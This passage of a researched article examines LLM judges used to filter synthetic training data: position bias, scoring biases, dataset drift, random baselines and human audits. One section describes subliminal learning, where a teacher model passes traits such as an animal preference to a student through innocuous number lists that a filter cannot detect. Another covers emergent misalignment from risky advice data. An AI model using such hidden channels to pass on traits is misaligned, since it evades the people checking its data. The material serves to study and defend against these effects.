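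Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test that year, with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46 percent and Claude v1 for 24 percent. When GPT-3.5's verdict changed, it nearly always favoured the first answer, whereas in Wang and colleagues' test the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT had favoured the second. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the prompt or the answers as well as the model. Renaming the two assistants raised Claude's consistency to 56 percent, so some of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

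These three judges had all declared ties when the two answers were identical, so a test with identical answers can miss a strong position bias. This makes the low figures Soumik obtained with such a test less reassuring.

Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges and used repeated runs to check for noise. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its most frequent verdict in 97 percent of repeated runs, but picked the same answer in both orders for 82 percent of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same answer in both orders for 57 percent of pairs on MT-Bench and 23 percent on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Its verdicts in repeated runs agreed about 90 percent of the time on both benchmarks, so noise can't explain the drop. A judge that does well on general questions may therefore need another swap test before it filters code.

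Shi and colleagues also found that judges were least consistent when two models had similar win rates. This is partly a result of their calculation, which gave each model half a win whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers and so pulled the two win rates together. Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence that the gap in quality between models matters, because GPT-4's changed verdicts fell from 37 to 4 when a weaker model replaced ChatGPT as the opponent.

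Recent judges vary widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports swap tests and repeated runs on 17 judges, done in March and April 2026. The tests used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The last column of the table shows how often a single run differed from the judge's majority verdict.

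| Judge | Changed with order, MT-Bench | Changed with order, JudgeBench | Differed from majority, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 6.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% | 5.0% |

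Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 change so few verdicts when the answers are swapped that many of those changes may be noise. Qwen 3 8B almost always gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, yet more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts depend on the order of the answers. A developer who only repeated prompts would mistake it for one of the most reliable judges. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the figures may be different when judges reason before giving a verdict.

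Filtering may require millions of verdicts, so position bias in small judges matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order changed 25 percent of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent from Qwen 3 4B and 76 percent from Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes come from noise rather than position bias.

### Where order enters a filter

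Position bias does the most direct damage when a developer uses the judge to build preference pairs for DPO, each with a better and a worse answer. Suppose the judge in the invented example labels 100 pairs, once each, and the better answer is equally likely to be in either position. Position determines 18 of the labels, and about 9 of those are wrong. Noise makes another 4 wrong. Even if all 74 stable verdicts are correct, about 13 labels train the student to prefer the worse answer.

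The errors become systematic if the order depends on how the answers were produced. A developer might always show the original answer before the revised one, or one generator's answers before another's. The judge would then choose the first source's answer in 14 of the 18 pairs where its choice depends on position, and the training set would contain too many answers from that source. If the candidates are interchangeable samples from a single generator, position bias still makes the selection worse but doesn't favour any particular kind of answer.

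A filter may also have the judge pick the best of several candidates in a single prompt. Shi and colleagues tried this with three answers, putting each in every position once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in every order tested in 82 percent of cases with two answers and 67 percent with three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share fell from 70 to 34 percent. Not all of the drop shows greater bias, because with three answers the judge has to pick the same winner three times instead of twice.

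A judge that scores several candidates in one prompt doesn't have to pick a single winner. Bashir and colleagues' judge saw up to five question-and-answer pairs about a German legal provision and could accept or reject them all. But a bad first pair could make the next look better than it is, and when two pairs are near-copies, their order may affect which one the judge rejects. The developer can test for this by moving the same candidate through all five positions and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts vary, scoring each candidate separately avoids the problem but requires up to five times as many calls.

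### Order effects in pointwise scoring

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still have position bias, because its prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated a scoring rubric as a multiple-choice question and rotated the descriptions of scores 1 to 5 so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. gpt-oss-20b picked the first 27.8 percent of the time, while the larger gpt-oss-120b picked all five positions about equally often.

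When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the order also changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The average difference between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points out of 5, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single difference was 0.80. A developer who moves accuracy from the top of a rubric to the bottom may therefore have to choose a new threshold.

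Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once using scores from a fixed order of score descriptions and once using scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these differences may only be broken ties, because averages can be fractions while single scores are whole numbers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering or relabeling the scores did not fundamentally change their overall distribution, except for the small Qwen 3 8B. Both results can be true, because individual scores can rise and fall without changing the distribution much.

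Order effects are less of a problem for a pointwise filter than for a pairwise one, because the judge scores every candidate with the same rubric in the same order. As with self-preference, adjusting the threshold corrects only the part of the bias that shifts all scores equally, so some candidates near the threshold will still pass or fail because of the prompt's layout.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the judge to ignore the order of the options hardly reduced the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging scores over several orders improved agreement with human scores, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave 70 percent of the improvement that ten orders gave, while averaging ten runs in the same order gave only 8 percent of it.

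### Pairwise or pointwise

Pairwise comparison can also magnify irrelevant differences between answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had liked less in each pair and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer then won about 35 percent of the time in pairwise comparisons and 9 percent of the time when the judge scored each answer separately. The pairwise verdicts already combined results from both orders of presentation, so position bias does not explain the gap.

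In a second test, all the answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, and the four judges were told to assess only whether answers followed those instructions. When they scored answers separately, they gave both answers in a pair the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time, but they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of pairwise comparisons. This favours pointwise scoring, although a judge that gives almost every answer the same score will also produce many correct ties, and will miss real differences.

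When scoring and pairwise comparison disagree, it can be hard to tell which is right. Yagubyan's two judges gave the two answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they often picked a clear winner in pairwise comparisons. The judges may have exaggerated trivial differences when comparing, or the scores may have been too coarse to reflect real ones. Only an independent check of the answers could determine which explanation is correct.

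Most filters score answers pointwise and need pairwise comparison only to choose among good answers to the same question. But when a developer uses it only to break ties between equal scores, the answers are close in quality, and position bias tends to be strongest in such cases.

### Judging both orders

Zheng and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, which is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Any other result is a tie. Chen and colleagues also used both orders when they compared AlpaGasus with other student models. In the invented example, this turns all 18 verdicts that depend on the slot into ties, along with about half of the 8 random ones, which leaves about 78 wins and 22 ties.

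The rule doubles the number of judge calls. Four answers to one prompt form six pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes 4. Zheng and colleagues suggest random ordering as an alternative that needs fewer calls. It works well for estimating a model's win rate over many questions, because the errors tend to cancel out. In a filter, random ordering also stops position bias from favouring one generator, but the filter acts on each verdict separately, so the 9 wrong labels stay in the data.

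Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from both orders instead of declaring a tie. With three runs in each order, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters on 62.5 percent of the questions, compared with 60.9 percent for six runs in a single order. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6 to 58.7 percent. On only 80 questions, these gains are one or two more correct verdicts for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT. Most of the benefit of swapping the order may therefore come from identifying doubtful pairs.

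They tested this by sending people the 16 questions on which GPT-4's verdicts had varied most across runs and orders. Agreement with the human verdicts rose to 73.8 percent. Those verdicts were also the answer key, so all 16 automatically counted as correct, but the increase shows that GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of them, compared with 30 of all 80. Variable verdicts therefore helped to find mistakes, although most of the mistakes were on other questions.

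A developer building preference pairs can drop ties, since a pair with no clear winner makes a poor training example. Someone who needs one answer per question has to break the tie, such as by choosing at random, using a stronger judge or asking a person.

A judge can pick the same winner in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. When swapping the answers didn't change the winner, the judges were right 60 to 69 percent of the time. When it did, the first verdict was right 47 to 51 percent of the time. That figure has to be close to half, because one of two opposite verdicts is always right.

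The paper also reports that a simple classifier, trained on a judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading the prompt), could predict from a single order whether a swap would change the winner. It predicted this better than a combination of other information from the same run. If the judge's weights are available, a developer could then reduce the number of calls by making the second call only for pairs that the classifier flags.

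## How a biased filter changes the dataset and the student

A judge's wrong verdicts matter only if they change what the student learns. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The judge rewards a feature that is not quality, such as length or markdown.
2. Some candidates have more of this feature than others.
3. The threshold keeps a larger share of the candidates that have it.
4. The student learns to reproduce what its training examples have in common.

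If all four are true, the student will show more of the feature than it would have without the filter.

The first premise has plenty of support. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. But a judge can also penalise the feature. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had judges score good answers and altered versions of them from 1 to 10. With a detailed rubric, GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 8.78 for padded answers and to 4.00 for answers with a factual error. The original answers came from the 50 questions on which GPT-4o had given the highest scores, so padding had little room to raise them. The test also had few answers near a filter's threshold, where bias matters most.

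Whether the second premise holds depends on the pool. If every candidate uses markdown, a preference for markdown can't change the share of answers that use it. Answers in a pool from several generators vary a good deal. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had twelve models answer the same questions. DeepSeek-V3's answers were on average 63 percent longer than those of Cohere's Command R+.

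The third premise usually follows from the first two, but not always, because a very small bonus carries few candidates over the threshold.

The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either 50 clean answers or 50 high-scoring altered ones. GPT-4o gave the student trained on clean answers an average score of 8.86 and the other student 8.46, while JudgeLM, a model trained as a judge, gave them 8.51 and 8.57. When 1,000 Alpaca examples were added to both sets, both judges scored the student trained on altered answers slightly higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that biased data can significantly degrade a model, but only GPT-4o's scores in the first comparison support this. They did not measure whether the students had started to pad their own answers.

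There is better evidence that students copy length and style. The student that Zhao and colleagues trained on the longest Alpaca examples wrote much longer answers than the one trained on judge-selected examples. Research on preference leakage shows that students also pick up traits of the model that generated their data, and that a related judge rewards those traits. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model developed a significant preference for certain formats even though biased examples made up less than 1 percent of its training data, and that later training could easily exploit this preference.

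### How the threshold changes the mix

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of candidates of type *x*, and let *k*(*x*) be the probability that the filter keeps a candidate of that type. Out of *N* candidates, *N* × *p*(*x*) are of type *x*, and the filter keeps about *N* × *p*(*x*) × *k*(*x*) of them. Dividing by the total number kept gives the new share, *q*(*x*):

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *k*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*) × *k*(*y*)

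The sum over all types is the overall share of the data that the filter keeps. Each type's share of the filtered dataset is therefore proportional to its original share times its probability of being kept.

In a hypothetical pool of 500 long and 500 short answers that are equally good, a judge with length bias keeps 60 percent of the long ones and 40 percent of the short ones. That leaves 300 long and 200 short answers, so the share of long answers rises from 50 to 60 percent. A developer who measured only filter precision could miss this shift, because the long answers are no worse than the short ones.

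The filter multiplies the odds of long to short candidates by 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. If the student reproduces the new mix exactly when it writes the next round's candidates, filtering with the same judge multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

| Round | Odds of long to short | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 77.1% |

After many rounds, nearly every answer would be long. Adding fresh data each round prevents this. If half of each training set came unfiltered from the original, evenly split pool, the share of long answers would be 55 percent after one round and 58 percent after three, and would level off at about 59 percent.

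A stricter threshold increases the effect of the same bias on the dataset. Suppose there are equal numbers of long and short answers, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the bias moves the long answers' curve up by half a standard deviation. A threshold at the short answers' average keeps 69 percent of long answers and 50 percent of short ones, so 58 percent of the kept set is long. A threshold two standard deviations higher keeps 6.7 percent of long answers and 2.3 percent of short ones, so 75 percent of the kept set is long. A developer who raises the threshold to keep out inaccurate answers may get a much less varied dataset.

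*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on data chosen by a reward model maximises the expected reward. This is good if the reward measures quality, but the proof also applies to a reward that favours length. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), retraining on verified data helps at first, but in the long run the model converges to the knowledge encoded in the verifier, and a biased verifier moves it away from the truth. The analysis covers simpler models than LLMs.

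Despite these problems, skipping the filter is no safer. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes a small model trained on another model's answers to arithmetic problems. Without verification, the small model did worse than the one that generated its data, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. Its accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier chose the examples.

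### Lost topics and words

A filter can change a dataset's mix of topics as well as its distribution of lengths. When ChatGPT filtered Alpaca for accuracy, it removed 88.16 percent of the coding examples, compared with 82.25 percent of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues identified coding examples by keywords such as "Python" and "C++", and found that the filter had cut them from 718 to 85.

The filter kept 11.84 percent of the coding examples and 17.75 percent of all examples, so a coding example was only two-thirds as likely to be kept as the average example. Coding's share of the dataset fell from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. If the filter had kept coding examples at the average rate, about 127 would have remained.

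The 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus model matched or beat the student trained on all of Alpaca on 22 of 29 skills in one test set. It had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness in coding to the loss of coding examples, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because the same model scored slightly higher than the full-data student on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

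Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) noticed a shift of this kind in their *CoT-Self-Instruct* pipeline and changed the filter to prevent it. Their generator reasons about two example instructions and then writes a new one. For each open-ended instruction, a model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the instruction receives the lowest score. An earlier version of this filter used the same threshold for every topic, which changed the mix of topics because typical scores differed between them.

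To correct this, they compared each instruction only with others from the same prompt. They sorted the example instructions into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming, and built 5,000 prompts, each with two examples from one category. The generator wrote 32 instructions from each prompt, and the filter kept the best one. The prompts therefore set the mix of topics in advance, regardless of how the reward model scored each topic.

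Keeping the best of every 32 instructions within each topic requires 160,000 instructions to obtain 5,000. It also doesn't remove a bias within a topic, because the programming instruction it selects may still be the one whose answers are in a style the reward model scores highly. If the generator is bad at a topic, the filter keeps the best of its bad examples instead of leaving the topic out.

For questions with checkable answers, Yu and colleagues used a different filter. The generator writes a question and its answer, and then the model solves the question several times. The filter drops the question if the most common solution differs from the original answer, because Yu and colleagues assume that such a question is either mislabelled or too difficult. Filtering improved the trained model, but like Meta's strict rule for coding data, it probably also removed some difficult questions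 whose original answers were correct.

A keyword requirement can remove a whole way of expressing something. In the formula, *k*(*x*) is zero for every candidate without the keyword, so *q*(*x*) is also zero, however common those candidates were. In an invented set of 100 correct notes about people on probation, 70 use the word "probation", 20 mention "court supervision" and 10 mention a "community sentence". A filter that requires "probation" keeps only the first 70. A classifier trained on these notes could learn to look for that one word and miss the other 30 percent of such cases in real records.

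Other words disappear as well, if they tend to appear alongside the discarded phrases. Generated text has little vocabulary to spare. Schaffelder and Gatt compared it with human text using Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words, *V*, grows with the length of a text, *n*:

*V*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^β

*K* and β are constants fitted to each text, and β is normally below 1 because new words become rarer as a text gets longer. Vocabulary grew much more slowly in the generated answers than in the human ones. Training on the output of several models instead of one made the students' own text less predictable, but training on human answers made it much less predictable still. A keyword requirement has the opposite effect, whichever model wrote the candidates.

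### Random selection as a baseline

Random selection keeps each topic and style in roughly its original proportion and takes almost no computation. A filter should therefore outperform a random sample of the same size, but many selection methods don't at large scale.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used six methods to select 10,000 examples from each of two collections, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples) and WildChat (about 440,000 English conversations). They trained Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on each selection and on five random ones. The table gives the average benchmark scores for four of the methods.

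| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen | OpenHermes, Llama | WildChat, Qwen | WildChat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

SelectIT is the closest to an LLM judge, since it has a model rate each example from 1 to 5. IFD measures how little the question helps a model predict the answer. DiverseEvol selects examples unlike those it has already chosen, and ZIP selects sets with little repetition. Xia and colleagues left out methods that use a stronger outside model as a judge, such as the AlpaGasus filter, because of the cost of scoring so many examples.

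None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection. The statistical test may have been too weak to find a difference, because it pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty. ZIP, for instance, beat all five random selections on WildChat with both models, but on OpenHermes its scores fell within the range of the random selections. It also took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

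Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. When they selected 326,000 examples for seven tasks at once, random selection that drew evenly from each source averaged 47.5, and only two of the methods they tested did better. The best, RDS+, averaged 50.9, slightly more than a hand-built mixture (49.5).

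The student trained on the IFD selection had the lowest average score, 35.7, but it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a language model grades the answers, compared with 43.2 for the student trained on the random selection. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with known answers, the IFD student scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the student trained on the random selection. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have preferred the IFD data.

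RDS+ selects training examples by similarity rather than quality. For each of some starting examples of the tasks the student should learn, it finds the training examples that produce the most similar internal activations in a language model. If the starting examples are too narrow, the student can score lower. In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection 74.7. But when the starting examples came from Arena-Hard, the set of difficult chatbot questions, the RDS+ average fell to 67.3.

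A newer test helps explain why random selection is hard to beat. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that favour difficult examples and found that random selection was often as good or better. They grouped the training examples into clusters of similar content and measured how far each selection's distribution over the clusters differed from that of the full dataset. Random selections always matched the full dataset most closely. The correlation between this difference and the student's accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so students trained on less representative selections tended to do worse. Some of this correlation may be due to size, since larger selections are both more representative and more useful.

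Pandia and colleagues also tried taking one example from each cluster, without looking at quality or difficulty. On single tasks, this roughly matched or beat random selection. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of task, it beat every other method when the selection was small. Xia and colleagues had similarly found that choosing the highest-scoring examples within each cluster, instead of from the whole collection, improved six of eight results.

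Supporters of filtering can cite *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), which reports that students trained on a selected tenth of a dataset beat the student trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. This shows that much of the data was redundant or harmful, but a random tenth might have done well too. The AlpaGasus experiment is better evidence because the student trained on the judge's selection beat one trained on a random selection of the same size, though the experiment was much smaller, with 52,000 examples to choose from.

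The stronger reply, I think, concerns what these studies tested.

Most of the scores in the large studies measured difficulty, similarity or variety, and the pools were existing collections rather than raw generator output. LLM judges are mainly used to remove wrong answers, which random selection keeps in their original proportion. If 40 percent of candidates are bad, about 40 percent of a random sample will be bad, whereas the filter in the first invented example reduced that share to 10 percent. The large studies give good reason to doubt that a general quality score can improve on a decent collection, but they give little reason to train on unchecked output.

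### Patterns across the whole dataset

A pointwise filter evaluates one candidate at a time, so it can't detect faults that show up only across the whole dataset. If every answer recommends the same brand of laptop, each recommendation may be reasonable, but the student will learn to recommend that brand. The filter also can't detect that a topic is missing, or that an otherwise harmless phrase is tiresome because it appears in every answer.

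Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. A prompt tells the generator, known in this research as the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
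2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program drops every continuation that has the wrong format or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student sometimes names cats far more often after training than before. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning, and the format filter in the original experiments removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data. A stricter filter of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none of the number lists mentions an animal.

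To check that the teacher's preference causes the change, researchers compare the student with a control. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from the same model without the preference, and counted only the difference from these controls as transfer. Another check is to shuffle the numbers within the responses, which destroyed the signal in the original experiments, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes.

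Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from independently initialised ones. Their theoretical argument, simplified here, explains why. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + εΔ the teacher's, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait and ε is small. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about ε*J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction ε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is ε‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompt is about numbers. The argument fails when the two models have unrelated weights, because Δ then has no particular meaning for the student.

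Experiments with larger models mostly fit this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated models, and found no transfer in either direction. But Tang and colleagues found that preferences can transfer without a shared base. They trained many students under various settings, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and counted those that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was.

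| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

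All of these results were statistically distinguishable from chance, but transfer was far stronger between copies of the same model.

Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the signal. They counted how often the teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. To the extent that frequencies carry the preference, no single list contains it. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding from other experiments that transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and that excluding these tokens from training mostly removes the transfer. A filter could find these tokens only by comparing several teachers' predictions.

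It is unclear how much this matters in ordinary pipelines. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, Qwen's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 percent, but only to 12.9 percent when it was tested without the standard system prompt (the opening instructions) used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect can't be purely a product of LoRA.

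The risk is greatest when the generator is a specially trained or prompted version of the student's base model. If the generator and student are identical and have the same prompt, there is no difference to pass on. Using a generator from an unrelated model family should remove most of the risk, but changing the judge would not, because the signal is in the generator's text.

### Removing the examples behind a behaviour

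If a student has learned an unwanted behaviour, a developer might try to find and remove the training examples responsible, then train again. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report that this often fails. They took an OLMo 3 model that had not yet gone through instruction tuning and trained it on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, giving politically liberal answers, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid.

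Rosser and Lee scored each example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using several methods. These included an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after the same number of examples had been removed at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal did little better than random removal, and at 10 percent it did no better.

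Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. The judge could have picked the wrong examples, since its prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. But that can't explain the result for bold text, because Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers.

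Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal answers and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of how an AI assistant talks, and that almost any instruction data brings them out. This limits the fourth premise of the argument about bias. A filter that keeps too many answers with markdown may change the student little if the student would have used markdown anyway. For the same reason, removing all markdown from the data might not help.

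Refusal was an exception, since removing the highest-scoring examples reduced it and adding such examples to the coding problems restored it. Filtering also worked in a test with a known source of harm. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible.

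| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EKFAC (estimates each example's influence from gradients) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge found 97 percent of the risky examples, and filtering with it eliminated the behaviour. This task was easier than the others because half of the dataset had the same recognisable fault, and training on the ordinary conversations alone did not produce the behaviour. Filtering out false answers about one subject may be similarly easy if the judge can recognise them.

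The experiments used a small sample of the usual training data, and the resulting model gave usable answers only about half the time, so filtering might have a different effect in a full training run. Removing examples was somewhat more effective, especially for the phrase about feelings, when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of OLMo that had been trained on less assistant-like text. Keeping a habit out of a student may therefore also require filtering the data from earlier stages of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about biological threats.

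## How to audit and correct a filter

A developer can find many of a filter's mistakes before training a student, by having people label a few hundred candidates:

1. Draw one random sample from the candidates that the filter kept and another from those it rejected.
2. Mix the samples and hide the scores, the verdicts and the generator's name, which could influence the labels.
3. Have at least two people label each candidate good or bad using written criteria, and settle their disagreements.
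4. Compare the labels with the filter's verdicts to estimate precision and recall.
5. Repeat the calculation for each topic, length range and generator.

If human labellers can't agree with each other, their labels are a poor standard for checking the judge. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* suggests a kappa of at least 0.61 between labellers.

In an invented example, a filter keeps 6,000 of 10,000 candidates. People label 200 kept candidates and 200 rejected ones, and find 180 good candidates in the kept sample and 60 in the rejected sample. That suggests the filter kept 5,400 good candidates (90 percent of 6,000) and rejected 1,200 (30 percent of 4,000). Precision is 0.90 and recall is 5,400 / 6,600, or 0.82. Using the raw sample counts would give a recall of 180 / 240, or 0.75, which is wrong because it ignores that the filter kept more candidates than it rejected.

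If 140 of the 200 rejected candidates had been good, recall would be only 0.66, but the kept sample would look the same. A developer who reads only what the filter kept therefore can't tell how many good candidates it rejected. This is why the recall of the Synth-PPD filter is unknown.

The overall figures can also hide a bias. Here are the same 10,000 candidates divided by length.

| Length | Candidates | Kept | Good and kept | Good but rejected | Precision | Recall |
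|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 96% | 71% |
| Long | 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 200 | 86% | 94% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 1,200 | 90% | 82% |

The short answers were good slightly more often than the long ones (68 percent versus 64 percent), but the filter kept far fewer of the short ones. High precision and low recall in one group suggest that the filter applies a stricter standard to that group.

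Small groups need extra labels. If 90 percent of a sample is good, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 200 labels and 8 with 50. A filter that compares answers in pairs also needs a swap test, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Criteria that change during labelling

People often revise their criteria as they read candidates. Someone might accept "Venus" as an answer to "Which planet is the hottest?", then decide after twenty more examples that a tutor should also explain why. The earlier and later labels would then follow different rules.

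Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that generates possible checks, either short programs or judge prompts, while a person marks outputs as good or bad. It then selects the checks that best match the person's marks. Nine people who used language models at work tried it. They needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking the outputs also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants went back to change earlier marks. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Nine participants are too few to show how common drift is, but it is easy to allow for.

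A developer can label a small pilot sample, rewrite the criteria, and then draw a fresh sample for the audit. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* likewise recommends refining the judge's prompt on one set of human-labelled examples and then testing it on new inputs. The judge's agreement with human labels on the examples used for refinement will usually be higher than its agreement on new inputs.

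### An audit of 100 steps

He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) published enough figures in *WebSTAR* to calculate both precision and recall. They were building training data for an agent that reads screenshots of websites and clicks, scrolls or types. An existing OpenAI agent attempted each of 1,326 tasks 16 times. GPT-4o then filtered out the failures, leaving 13,338 attempts.

Even successful attempts contained many bad steps, such as misplaced clicks. So o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, graded each step from 0 to 10. It considered alternative actions and lowered the score if one was better. The student saw whole attempts, including the bad steps, but trained to reproduce only the steps that scored above 5. This way, it could still learn to recover from mistakes.

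The researchers also graded 100 random steps themselves. In this table, a score of 5 or more counts as acceptance.

| | o4-mini accepted | o4-mini rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 36 | 16 | 52 |
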